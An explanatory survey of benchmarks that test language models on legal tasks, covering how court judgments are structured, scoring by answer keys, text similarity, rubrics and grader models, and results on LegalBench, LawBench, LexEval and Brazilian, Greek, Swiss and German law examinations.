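# Benchmarks of language models on legal tasks: answering legal questions and drafting court judgments

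## Legal tasks, court judgments and the ways of scoring them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Researchers use it to compare language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar systems, which produce text in reply to written instructions. Some legal benchmarks consist of short tasks, such as naming the type of a contract clause. Others use multiple-choice papers from bar examinations, essay questions from law schools, or the complaints and defences that lawyers write for clients. A few extend to judgments, the written decisions that resolve court cases.

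Papers on legal benchmarks use the English word "sentence" for two different things. In Portuguese, *sentença* means a court's judgment in any kind of case, civil or criminal, and some Brazilian researchers translate it as "sentence". *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian examinations for judges, calls the writing of a civil judgment "sentence drafting" and also uses "sentencing" for the setting of punishment. *JuDGE* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Chinese criminal cases, has a data field called "Sentence" that holds the length of a prison term. Here, *judgment* means the court's written decision, with its reasons and orders, and *penalty* means the punishment that a criminal judgment imposes.

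### The parts of a judgment

Article 489 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure (Câmara dos Deputados, 2015) requires a judgment to have three parts. The report names the parties, summarises the claim and the defence, and records the main events of the proceedings. In the grounds, the judge analyses the questions of fact and law. In the operative part, the judge decides the questions that the parties submitted. Only the operative part becomes final, according to a course on writing judgments from TRT-2, the regional labour court in São Paulo. This part must settle whether a debt exists, who owes it to whom, what is due and, if possible, how much. Criminal judgments have the same three parts, and Article 381 of the Code of Criminal Procedure (reproduced by the law-course site Trilhante) also requires the judge to name the articles of law applied.

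Under the civil code, a decision counts as unreasoned if the judge quotes or paraphrases a statute without explaining how it applies to the case, gives reasons that would justify any other decision equally well, or does not address an argument that could in theory defeat the conclusion. Fluent legal prose can have all of these defects, so a judgment drafted by a language model may read well and still count as unreasoned.

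Chinese judgments have more parts. Su and colleagues distinguish a heading, a description of the facts, the court's reasoning, the result and an ending, and illustrate them with a fraud case. The heading identifies the court and the defendant. The description of the facts states that in December 2017 he took 81,000 yuan from a victim on the pretext of arranging medical treatment. In its reasoning, the court treats this as fraud and weighs his remorse against the large sum and the harm to society. The result cites four articles of the Criminal Law, convicts him of fraud and sentences him to one year and two months in prison and a fine of 20,000 yuan. The ending states that he has ten days to appeal. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *ChJGBench* also covers civil and administrative cases, count six parts because they separate the background of the case from the heading.

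Each part depends on the one before. If the facts did not include the 81,000 yuan, the court could not call the amount large in its reasoning. If the reasoning did not establish fraud, the court could not cite Article 266, which defines that crime, and the prison term would have no basis. Within the facts, the court first sets out what the prosecution alleges, then how the defendant and defence counsel answer, and then what it finds to be true, according to the course notes in Sun Yat-sen University's *判决、裁决和决定* ("Judgments, Rulings and Decisions"). In June 2018 the Supreme People's Court told judges to explain their reading of the law and the facts more carefully in the reasoning, according to China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment* (2019).

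### Rule, facts, conclusion

Legal reasoning, in its simplest form, applies a rule to facts and draws a conclusion. Su and colleagues describe it as a syllogism in which the statutes and precedents are the major premise, the facts of the case are the minor premise, and the decision follows from the two. Law schools teach the same scheme as IRAC, which stands for issue, rule, application, conclusion. In Cooley Law School's *It's All About IRAC*, Otto Stockmeyer illustrates it with a classic syllogism. The issue is whether Socrates is mortal, the rule is that all men are mortal, the application is that Socrates is a man, and the conclusion is that he is mortal. Georgia State University's *The IRAC Model of Legal Reasoning* recommends the scheme for exam essays and for exercises in which a student decides a case as the judge.

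In the fraud case, the issue is whether the defendant committed fraud, the rule is Article 266, the application is the false promise of treatment and the lost money, and the conclusion is the conviction.

Real cases are seldom as simple as the Socrates example. Courts may disagree about which rule governs, or the facts may support two readings. Stockmeyer adds a fifth letter to his own version of the scheme, O for "on the other hand", so that students argue both sides. The scheme fits penalties least well. A syllogism can lead to a conviction, but it can't show why the sentence should be fourteen months instead of twelve, because the law usually gives a range and the judge picks a point in it after weighing matters such as remorse.

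### A question and a judgment on the same dispute

Two kinds of written task recur in legal benchmarks. Discursive questions require reasoned prose on a stated point of law, while drafting tasks require a complete legal document.

Rosa Lima rented a flat from Paulo Reis for five years and paid a deposit of 3,000. When the lease ended on 31 March 2025, he kept all of it: 900 for a door that she admits breaking and 2,100 for repainting faded walls. On 10 March 2026 she sued for the 3,000 and for another 1,000 for distress, but offered no evidence of the distress. Reis replied that she had sued too late and that his deductions were fair. Suppose that the law lets a landlord deduct the cost of damage but not of ordinary wear, requires tenants to sue for a deposit within one year of the end of the lease, and compensates distress only if it is proved.

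A discursive question might be "May a landlord charge a departing tenant for repainting walls that faded over five years? Give reasons." Four sentences are enough to answer it: "The issue is whether fading is damage or ordinary wear. A landlord may deduct only for damage. Paint fades in any flat over five years, whatever the tenant does. So the landlord may not charge for repainting."

The drafting task has a shorter prompt ("Give judgment in Lima's case") but takes much longer to carry out. The writer must identify the four issues without being told what they are. The time limit comes first, because if Lima sued too late, the rest of her claim to the deposit fails. She sued three weeks inside the limit. The door, the walls and the distress follow, each with its own rule, application and conclusion. The operative part must combine the four conclusions into an order that Reis pay 2,100, with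 the claim for distress dismissed. Under Brazilian procedure, the judge would also have to fix the interest and the date from which it runs, and could not award more than Lima had claimed. One of the civil papers in *Magis-Bench* sets a similar task, in which the candidate receives the facts of a tax dispute, must answer each of the parties' arguments, and may not add facts.

Drafting a judgment therefore includes answering the discursive question. A model could answer the question about paint perfectly and still write a bad judgment because it overlooked the distress claim or got the subtraction wrong. It could also fail at both tasks because it has not learned the rule on wear. A low drafting score alone does not show which of these happened.

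### Three ways of scoring

The easiest method is to score answers against a fixed key. The Lima dispute becomes a multiple-choice item ("How much must Reis repay: nothing, 900, 2,100 or 3,000?") and a program checks the letter, so the score doesn't depend on who marks it. But a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and the letter gives no reasons. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal prose, considers such formats reliable tests of a different skill from legal writing, and cites an experiment in which help from GPT-4, a 2023 model, raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions and not at all on essays.

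A drafted judgment can instead be compared with a reference judgment, the one the court issued in the case. One way is to measure how similar the texts are. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings. The other way is to extract the elements that matter, such as the charge, the cited articles and the prison term, and compare each with its counterpart. Chinese judgments are well suited to extraction because courts introduce the reasoning and the result with stock phrases that a program can find.

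Text similarity measures legal correctness poorly. A judgment that orders Reis to pay 3,000 differs by a single number from one that orders him to pay 2,100. Hu and colleagues warn that a draft in the right format may score well even if its charges or statutes are wrong. In the figures Nagl collects for legal summaries, experts' scores had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE and 0.07 with BERTScore, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Comparing extracted elements is much sounder, but it covers only what someone thought to extract, and the quality of an argument is hard to extract.

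The third method uses a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain and the points for each item. A rubric for the Lima judgment might look like this.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Holds that Lima sued in time | 2 |
| Allows the deduction of 900 for the door | 1 |
| Refuses the deduction for the walls, as ordinary wear | 2 |
| Rejects the claim for distress, for lack of proof | 2 |
| Orders Reis to pay 2,100 | 2 |
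| Fixes the interest on that sum | 1 |

A draft that meets every criterion except the one on distress earns 8 points out of 10, a scoring rate of 80%. The criteria are atomic, meaning that each tests one requirement, which a draft either meets or does not. "Fixes interest and costs" would not be atomic, because a draft could fix one without the other. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal tasks, experts write a separate rubric for every task under similar rules. The criteria together must cover the core requirements, no two may test the same point, and a grader must be able to check each from the answer alone. The work is expensive, with each expert receiving between $44 and $74 per task for the rubric and a reference answer.

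A person or a second language model can apply the rubric. Much of the literature calls such a model an "LLM judge", but *grader model* is clearer in a field about courts. Grader models make it practical to apply rubrics to thousands of answers, and researchers study how closely they agree with expert graders.

### Why drafting strains all three

Many different judgments in the same case can be correct. Another court might have noticed that Lima's door was old, allowed 600 for it and ordered Reis to pay 2,400. No answer key can list every acceptable judgment, and a comparison with the reference judgment would mark that sum as an error, as would the rubric above, on two criteria. Under German examination law, as Nagl explains, an examiner may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, but may give fewer points to a weakly argued one. Nagl proposes giving credit for the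 argument whatever its result, which works for the door but less well for the time limit. Suppose the law were unclear about when the year begins, and a draft held, on good grounds, that Lima was late. It would earn the 2 points for that argument but lose the points for the door and the walls, which it would rightly not discuss. A sound judgment would then get a low score out of ten. If the grader instead leaves out the criteria for steps that no longer arise, a much shorter draft can come close to full marks. Nagl leaves it to the examiner to set a rule for this choice.

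Leaving something out of a judgment can be a legal error. Suppose a draft orders Reis to pay the correct 2,100 but never mentions his defence about the time limit. Under the Brazilian code the decision would count as unreasoned, because that defence could have defeated the claim to the deposit. The draft would still get full marks against the answer key, and its text similarity score would fall only slightly because of the missing paragraph. A rubric would catch the omission if its writer had foreseen it. Rubrics are weaker at catching things that should not be there, and under the six criteria above a draft would lose no points for inventing a witness. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a grader model, given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, awarded 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three model-written judgments that the examining committee had failed for fundamental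 errors.

An early mistake in a judgment can cause later ones. Wu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *JUSTICE*, a system for drafting Chinese judgments, divide a judge's work into searching for statutes and earlier cases, forming a preliminary conclusion, and writing. They argue that if the search finds the wrong material, the conclusion suffers, and so does the document built on it. In a criminal case, the wrong charge leads to the wrong articles and often the wrong range of penalties, so a benchmark that scores charge, articles and prison term separately may count one mistake three times.

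In the Lima case, a draft that miscounts the year and dismisses the claim to the deposit would lose 8 of the 10 points through one arithmetic error. German examiners are not allowed to penalize such an error again in the steps that follow from it, so they judge those steps against the candidate's own earlier decision. That is fair to a student, because the examination is meant to measure knowledge. But Lima would not get her 2,100, and from her side the low score is about right. Whoever writes the scoring rules for drafted judgments has to decide whether to measure the drafter's knowledge or the outcome for the parties.

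## Tests with fixed answers: classification, multiple choice and outcome prediction

The makers of a test with an answer key don't have to make that decision, because no later step depends on any item. Such tests are also cheap to write. For *LexEval*, a Chinese benchmark of 14,150 questions, Li, Ai and colleagues (2024) paid legal experts 70 cents for each new question that passed inspection, a tiny fraction of the cost of a task in *LexRubric*.

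### Sorting legal texts

*LexGLUE*, which Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2021, combines seven existing sets of English-language legal data. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as about 235,000 items. In one of the sets, CaseHOLD, the model picks the holding of a US case (the point of law that the court decided) from a list. In most of the others, it assigns labels to texts. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that the model found).

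Chalkidis and colleagues designed *LexGLUE* for an older kind of model, which learned each task from thousands of labelled examples. By 2023 models could attempt a new task from instructions and a handful of examples, so researchers could build a benchmark from many small tasks instead of a few large ones. For *LegalBench*, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) put out a call for contributions and assembled 162 tasks from 36 sources, many of them created by lawyers and legal scholars.

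The tasks cover six types of reasoning. Four are the steps of the IRAC scheme, from spotting the issue to reaching the conclusion. The other two are interpretation, such as deciding what a contract clause allows, and rhetorical understanding, such as deciding whether a sentence in a court opinion defines a term. Nearly three quarters of the tasks test interpretation, and most concern contracts or corporate law. In 112 tasks the model chooses between two answers, and only seven require open-ended text.

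In one conclusion task, the model must name the law that governs a contract. It receives the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) governs sales of goods in the United States, while judge-made common law governs contracts for land and services. For a contract in which Alice sells Bob her bike for $50, the answer is the UCC.

In some tasks one answer is far more common than the other. If 90 of 100 contract clauses give no right to audit the other party's books, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. Guha and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the "yes" items and the accuracy on the "no" items. On this measure, such a model scores 50%. Incite-Base, a small open model, did give the same answer to every item in nine of the issue-spotting tasks.

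Guha and colleagues tested 20 models in 2023, and GPT-4 scored highest in every category, with 89.9 for conclusions, 82.9 for issue-spotting, 79.4 for rhetorical understanding, 75.2 for interpretation and 59.2 for recalling rules. Its lowest score was on the tasks that required it to know the law, whereas the prompts for the conclusion tasks supplied the law.

### Predicting what a court decided

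In outcome prediction, the court's decision serves as the answer key, so no one has to write one. The main Chinese collection, CAIL2018, holds 2.6 million criminal cases. The model predicts the articles of law, the charge and the prison term from the facts of each case. Two later benchmarks took items from CAIL2018 and scored them differently.

*LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested 51 models on 20 tasks on Chinese law. In one task, the model receives the facts of a case and the charge, and must give the prison term in months. One case involves a former local official named Yang, who took 140,000 yuan in fees that villagers had paid and 51,765 yuan of village funds to support his eyeglass factory. He returned all the money eleven days after the second withdrawal. The correct answer is ten months, the term the court imposed.

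Exact matching is too harsh a test for predicting prison terms because it gives no credit for near misses. Fei and colleagues instead take the logarithm of the gap between the predicted and actual terms and rescale it to a score between 0 and 1. This metric is too lenient. GPT-4 scored 82.6 out of 100, but Fuzi-Mingcha, a small Chinese legal model, scored 77.2 even though it answered only 7% of the benchmark's four-option case questions correctly. Li and colleagues turned CAIL2018's prison terms into multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 answered 53.7% correctly. Qwen-14B-Chat, a weaker Chinese model, got 27.9% without examples but beat GPT-4 with 61.2% when given three worked examples. A model's measured skill at predicting penalties therefore depends on both the metric and the prompt.

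*LawBench* also has a version of the task in which the prompt includes the text of the article, which gives the range of prison terms the law allows. A judge would start from that range, but most of the models Fei and colleagues compared did no better with it, and GPT-4's score fell slightly to 81.9.

Marking by program still involves choices about what counts as correct. Models often show their working, so in the task of adding up the proceeds of a crime, Fei and colleagues accept an answer if any number in it matches the correct amount. In their sample item, a theft of chickens worth 2,094 yuan, the case text already gives that figure, so a model that copied out every number in the text would pass.

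GPT-4 came first on both *LawBench* and *LexEval* when they were released, averaging 52.4 on each. *LawBench* compared 51 models in 2023, and *LexEval* compared 38 models on 23 tasks in 2024.

### GPT-4's percentile on the bar examination

The best-known claim about a language model and the law concerns the US bar examination. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes the examination as usually taking two days, one for 200 multiple-choice questions and the other for written work. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored about 297 out of 400, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the uniform version of the examination. OpenAI placed the result in the top tenth of test-takers.

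A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it depends on the group. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that GPT-4's score was near the 90th percentile only against people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed the previous July. GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile against a July sitting and at about the 62nd against first-time candidates. Among those who passed, the people who go on to practise law, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but criticised how Katz and colleagues had graded the written answers.

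GPT-4 still passes the examination despite this. Corbo repeats the claim that its average performance exceeds that of human candidates, which still holds for the examination as a whole but not for the essays. Martínez put GPT-4's essays at about the 48th percentile of the July candidates and the 42nd of the first-timers. The multiple-choice paper counts for half of the total, so a very good result there hid an average one on the essays, the part of the examination closest to legal writing.

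### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the strongest models score so close to the top, or to one another, that the differences no longer show which is better. *LegalBench* is now saturated. On the *LegalBench* leaderboard maintained by Vals AI, a model-testing company, the three best models on 13 October 2026 were Claude Fable 5 (88.56%), Claude Fable 5.1 (88.51%) and Gemini 4 Argon (88.30%). The first and third models are 0.26 percentage points apart, and Claude Fable 5 scored higher than its successor.

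Models may be unable to earn some of the missing 11 points because a few of the answer keys are debatable. One task is to classify trademarks by how distinctive they are. Guha and colleagues classified "Trim", for nail clippers, as descriptive and marked Claude-1, a 2023 model, wrong for calling it suggestive, but trademark lawyers often dispute that distinction.

The top models can have similar scores on a benchmark before it is saturated. On 5 November 2026, half a point separated the top three models on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, which tests agents on research into US law. But the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored only 55.77%, so a better model could still score much higher.

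Models also seem to have plenty of room to improve on the two Chinese benchmarks. *PoliLegalLM* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for eight large general models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. Qwen3-235B scored highest on *LawBench* with 59.7, just ahead of GPT-5 with 59.2, and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro scored highest on *LexEval* with 66.0. These are small gains over GPT-4's 52.4 for a period in which models improved a great deal.

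Scores differ from model to model, but *LawBench* and *LexEval* rank the eight models differently. Of the 28 pairs of models, 11 are in the same order on both benchmarks and 17 are in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.21 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones). Qwen3.5-397B, for example, is second on *LexEval* and seventh on *LawBench*. Both benchmarks are supposed to measure competence in Chinese law, so a buyer who relied on either one would be choosing a model partly because of that benchmark's particular tasks and metrics.

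*LexEval* has four tasks in which the model writes text, such as summaries and legal analysis, and a program scores them by ROUGE, which measures how much wording the text shares with a reference text. GPT-4 averaged 23 on these tasks in 2024. GPT-5 averaged 21, and none of the eight models reached 26. Fuzi-Mingcha, the small model that did badly on case questions, averaged 31. The low correlations with experts' scores that Nagl collected suggest that ROUGE is a poor measure of legal writing, rather than that models have become worse at it since 2023.

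Scores can also be too high if a model's training data include the test items or the documents behind them, because the model may reproduce a memorized answer. This is called contamination. On *LawBench*'s reading-comprehension task, Fuzi-Mingcha scored 97.6, and none of the other leading models reached 65. Given Fuzi-Mingcha's results elsewhere, Fei and colleagues suspect contamination.

Outliers this clear are rare, and usually nobody outside the company can check whether a model was trained on the test material. Guha and colleagues note that the makers of commercial models disclose little about their training, and that some *LegalBench* tasks may have leaked into it. Eleven of *LexEval*'s 23 tasks reuse existing datasets, though Li and colleagues say they tried to avoid those that model developers had already used heavily. Leakage is a particular risk for outcome prediction, because the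 judgment itself contains the answer. Huang and colleagues drew the training text for their model PoliLegalLM from a pool that included 86.4 million Chinese judgment documents, and a collection of that size could easily contain cases from CAIL2018.

Their model also came first on *LawBench*, with 61.0, ahead of general models many times its size. Huang and colleagues had trained it to predict charges, articles and penalties before training it on other legal tasks, and several *LawBench* tasks test those same predictions. This training is not contamination, and it is sensible for a court that wants such predictions, but it makes the score a weaker guide to how the model would handle other kinds of legal work. Fei and colleagues had warned in 2023 that training on the task formats alone could produce exceptionally high scores.

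### What an answer key leaves unmarked

*LegalBench* also checks reasoning. For the conclusion tasks, Guha and colleagues told three commercial models to explain their answers, and a person with legal training judged separately whether each explanation was free of errors and whether it contained any analysis. In the bike case, an explanation that the UCC governs the contract because the UCC governs has no errors, but it also has no analysis. To count as analysis, the explanation has to include the point that a bike is a good. The results are shown below with the scores for the bare conclusions.

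| Model (2023) | Right conclusion | Explanation without errors | Explanation with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude-1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |

The comparison is rough, since in six of the tasks the marker read only 30 explanations each, but GPT-3.5 scored almost 20 points lower on its explanations than on its conclusions. In one example, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000. A US federal court can hear such a case only if the parties come from different states and the claim exceeds $75,000. GPT-3.5 concluded that the court had no jurisdiction, which is right because the sum is too small. But it added that the parties did not meet the other condition "because Sophia and Ava are both from different states", when being from different states is what meets it. An answer key gives this answer full marks,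 though the error would be embarrassing in a judgment. The gap for GPT-4 was only 8 points, so it may have shrunk further in newer models.

Completeness is harder to test with an answer key. Each *LegalBench* task isolates one step, as Guha and colleagues acknowledge, but a lawyer has to carry out every step on the same facts and, as in the Lima case, find every issue without help.

For *LegalBench*, Guha and colleagues also chose only questions with an objectively correct answer and excluded those on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Real files often lack a fact that matters. If nobody had told the court when Lima's lease ended, the right response would be to ask, but a test that offers only "in time" and "too late" doesn't allow that response. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test of whether models recognise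 such ambiguity, with 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law. The data company Scale AI and Singapore's media regulator released it in November 2026.

The survey by Hu and colleagues adds that a right answer may be of little practical use. The privacy questions in *LexEval* mostly test whether a model knows privacy law, not whether it would protect a client's secrets. Hu and colleagues want future benchmarks to consist mainly of writing tasks, because lawyers and judges give their reasoning in prose. In Yang's case, the *LawBench* item is complete once the model has written "10 months", but a judge would still have to explain how much weight the prompt repayment deserved and why it did not reduce the term to eight months.

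## Written law and bar examinations

Law schools and bar associations have long tested whether people can give reasons for their legal conclusions, and researchers have begun to use their exams to test language models. The questions are public, new ones appear every year, and lawyers know what a pass means. Some examining bodies also publish marking guides, which saves researchers much of the work of writing rubrics.

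The marking guides differ a great deal. Brazil's bar examiners issue one for every question, with points for each element of the answer. Thai examiners use a single scale for all essay questions, which the Thai Bar Council issued in 2014. The grader model in *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, follows the same scale. Out of ten points, the right result with unusable reasoning earns at most 1, a wrong result with good reasoning earns 2 to 4, and only the right result with very good reasoning earns 9 or 10. If the law on Lima's time limit were unclear, and the official answer were that she sued in time, a well-argued judgment against her could earn no more than 4 on this scale, but a German examiner could not mark it as wrong. Greek examiners have no explicit guidelines and use their discretion when comparing each script with a model solution, according to *GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis,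 Galanis and colleagues, 2025).

### The Brazilian bar examination

Law graduates in Brazil must pass the bar association (OAB) exam before they can practise. The exam takes place three times a year. More than 100,000 candidates take it each time, and 20% to 45% pass. The first phase has 80 multiple-choice questions. In the second, each candidate picks one of seven areas of law (administrative, civil, constitutional, labour, business, criminal or tax), drafts a legal document worth 5 points and answers four open-ended questions worth 1.25 points each. The candidate must work out from the facts which document the case needs, such as a lawsuit, an appeal or a contract. Candidates need 6 of the 10 points to pass this phase.

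Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, turned the second phase into a benchmark, *OAB-Bench*. It has 105 questions, five from each of the seven papers in three editions, all held in 2024. They chose recent editions so that the questions would not be in the models' training data. For every question, the examiners publish a commented answer and a table showing how points are allocated.

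One criminal-law question from the 41st edition concerns a convicted man who has died, and his daughter Janaína. The expected answer to part A is "no". Candidates earn 0.20 points for the principle that a penalty cannot pass from the convicted person to anyone else, 0.35 for stating that his death ends the state's power to punish, and 0.10 for citing the Criminal Code, the Constitution or the American Convention on Human Rights as a legal basis. They may name the principle in any of four ways. In part B, they earn 0.50 for stating that a court can still review the conviction after his death, and 0.10 for citing either of two articles of the Code of Criminal Procedure.

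The table also lists the totals an examiner may award for part A: 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. An answer that relies on the death alone and cites Article 107 of the Criminal Code gets 0.45. One that gives both reasons but no article gets 0.55. The list has no 0.10, so "No, under Article 107" earns nothing, consistent with the warning to candidates that merely citing a provision does not score. A good argument with the wrong article loses little, since the authorities are worth only 0.20 of the 1.25 points (16%) over both parts.

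The points table for a legal document is longer. Pires and colleagues reproduce a simplified one from an older criminal law exam, in which candidates had to draft a criminal complaint for defamation. It gives 0.10 points for addressing the right court, 0.60 for setting out the facts, and 1.30 for the legal classification (the offence, a ground for a higher penalty, and the overlap of several crimes). The requests to the court, such as summoning the defendant, hearing the witnesses and fixing a minimum compensation, are worth 2.10 together. Most of these elements are close to atomic criteria, and none measures how persuasive the document is.

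OpenAI's reasoning model o1 graded the answers. It received the question, the commented answer, the points table and the candidate's answer, and was told to give each part either all of its points or none. On three scripts by real candidates, its marks were within 0.2 points of the official mark for two and 1.4 points too high for the third. Grading one model took 189 requests and cost $50 to $55, so Pires and colleagues tested only four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 7.93 and passed all 21 papers. GPT-4o averaged 6.87 and passed 18, the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 averaged 6.55 and passed 16, and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 5.21 and passed 5. GPT-4o scored 8.30 on administrative law in the 39th edition and 3.60 in the 41st, so a single paper would have been an unreliable measure of its ability.

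Those scores are now out of date. In *Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report scores out of 10 of 9.05 for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.73 for GPT-5.2, 7.49 for their own Sabiá-4 and 6.33 for Qwen3-235B. Maritaca AI, which develops the Sabiá models, also employs the makers of the benchmark, but its models do not lead the ranking.

Contamination may explain part of the gain. The exam papers and their guides date from 2024 and are online, so a model trained in 2025 could have learned them, while the models in the first test probably could not. New editions come out three times a year and could remedy this if someone keeps adding them to the benchmark.

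Differences in the models' bar exam scores don't seem to come from how well they recognise statutes. Laitz and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test in which a model matches extracts to Brazilian federal laws. Sabiá-4 scored 97.4% on it, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.9% at the same low reasoning setting with which it scored 9.05 on the bar papers.

### Marking against a professor's answer

University examinations provide more questions, but their answers are less uniform. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) draws on 340 examinations in German and English from 116 courses at the University of Zurich. It has 2,841 open questions, each with the professor's answer, and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. Some of the professors' answers are only lists of keywords, with a plus for a condition the student must affirm, a minus for one the student must deny, and both signs where the student may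 argue either way.

Three grader models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, compare each answer with the professor's and mark it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The lowest of the three marks becomes the score. Models tend to give higher marks to their own answers and those of related models, and using the lowest mark prevents a single generous mark from raising the score, but it also lowers every score. GPT-5 came first with 70.20 out of 100, although each grader's marks alone would have given it between 76 and 79. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.40, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.86, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 10.00. Models did better on international law than on Swiss law, and better in English than in German, though the English and German questions come from different examinations.

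A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, the leader on the Brazilian papers, scored only 55.38, just behind the much older GPT-4o, possibly because of a limit on output length. Fan and colleagues gave reasoning models 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) for their private reasoning and answer combined, and a model that reasons at length can run out before it finishes writing. The same limit could explain why GPT-5-nano scored 27.25, below the older GPT-4.1-nano's 43.68. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) found in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German law, that a limit of 8,000 tokens had cut off many solutions, and they generated 1,072 of them again with a limit of 20,000.

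Scores on the multiple-choice part of *LEXam* also depend heavily on the number of options. On the same 385 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 68.6% correctly with four options and 35.6% with 32.

### Putting the law in the prompt

A model that writes an essay from memory may fail because it can't recall the rule or because it can't apply it. Some benchmarks separate these two causes by supplying the law.

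The Greek bar examination suits this approach because candidates may bring the legal codes. Chlapanis and colleagues took 310 questions from 65 exam papers set between 2015 and 2024. One question asks who is liable when a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient with acid from a mislabelled bottle. The answer must cite the relevant fact, Article 914 of the Civil Code for the assistant's negligence, and Article 922 for her employer's liability. The prompt contains whole chapters of the codes, 62,000 tokens on average, which include the relevant articles and many irrelevant ones.

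Each answer receives three scores from 1 to 10, for its use of the facts, its cited articles and its analysis, and the final score is their average. Lawyers highlighted the passages of the official solution that matter for each score, and the grader model GPT-4.1-mini checks the answer against them. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first in 2025 with 8.7 for facts, 8.2 for articles and 8.4 for analysis. Articles was the lowest score for every model for which Chlapanis and colleagues reported all three, even though the models were given the text, but it was never more than 0.3 below analysis. The gap between the facts score and the other two was much larger for weaker models. Gemma-3-27B, a small open model, scored 7.5 for facts, 5.7 for articles and 5.8 for analysis.

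Lawyers in practice have to find the relevant chapters themselves, so a follow-up, *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026), tests whether systems can find the articles for 283 of the questions in a pool of 6,308 articles. *GPBam* (2026) has models solve each of 81 German public-law cases with and without retrieved statutes, and separately tests whether they can recite articles. When statutes are supplied, the prompt states that the selection is incomplete and partly irrelevant, and that missing provisions may still apply.

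Testers can supply precedents in the same way. *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, 2025) pairs 169 essay questions from the Korean bar examination with the 550 court decisions needed to answer them, and with 2,739 rubric items, about 16 per question. Supplying the decisions shows how much of a model's weakness was missing knowledge. Oh tested more than 30 models and found large gaps, particularly on the essays. Reasoning models did consistently better than general ones.

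### German case solutions

German law students learn to solve a case in four steps. They state the rule that might apply, define its elements, fit the facts to each element (*Subsumtion*), and then give the result. In the case of Lima's walls, a student would write that Reis may deduct the cost of repainting if the walls were damaged, that damage means deterioration beyond ordinary wear, that these walls faded over five years of normal use, and that Reis therefore may not deduct the cost. German judgments give the result first, so the examinations test the reasoning that a judgment needs but not its form.

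Nagl and colleagues assembled 581 published cases from a journal for law students, 15 new cases and 531 short questions on legal principles. Their rubric for the full cases has ten dimensions, from the correctness of the result to the quality of the language. The dimensions that follow the four steps account for 90 of the 100 points, and a solution needs 50 points to pass. The grader model was GPT-5.4-mini.

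On the published cases in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 61.8 points and passed 83% of the time, GPT-5.4 averaged 60.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 58.7. The best open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 50.1 and passed 45%, and Llama 4 passed 4%. The journal is online, so some models may have trained on the cases and their solutions. The 15 new, unpublished cases gave broadly the same ranking, but Nagl and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out contamination, since contamination that helped every model equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

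Text similarity measured answer quality better here than it does for legal summaries. On the new cases, ROUGE had a correlation of 0.69 with the rubric score. Nagl and colleagues attribute this to the fixed pattern of German solutions, which leads good answers to share many phrases and citations with the reference.

### Models and human candidates

People sit the same examinations, so models' scores can be compared with theirs. In India, only an Advocate-on-Record may file a case in the Supreme Court, and lawyers need four years of practice and a year of training before they can sit the examination for that title. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with the top scorer of 2023 on three of the examination's four papers. Five Advocates-on-Record marked the scripts in pairs without being told which came from a person. The table shows the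 best model in this study and in two others, and who marked the model and human answers.

| Examination | Best model | Score | People's score | Marked the model | Marked the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek bar, 310 questions (Chlapanis and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 8.40 of 10 | 7.78, average candidate | GPT-4.1-mini | Official examiners |
| German cases, 15 new ones (Nagl and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 69.3 of 100 | 50.0, mostly law students | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
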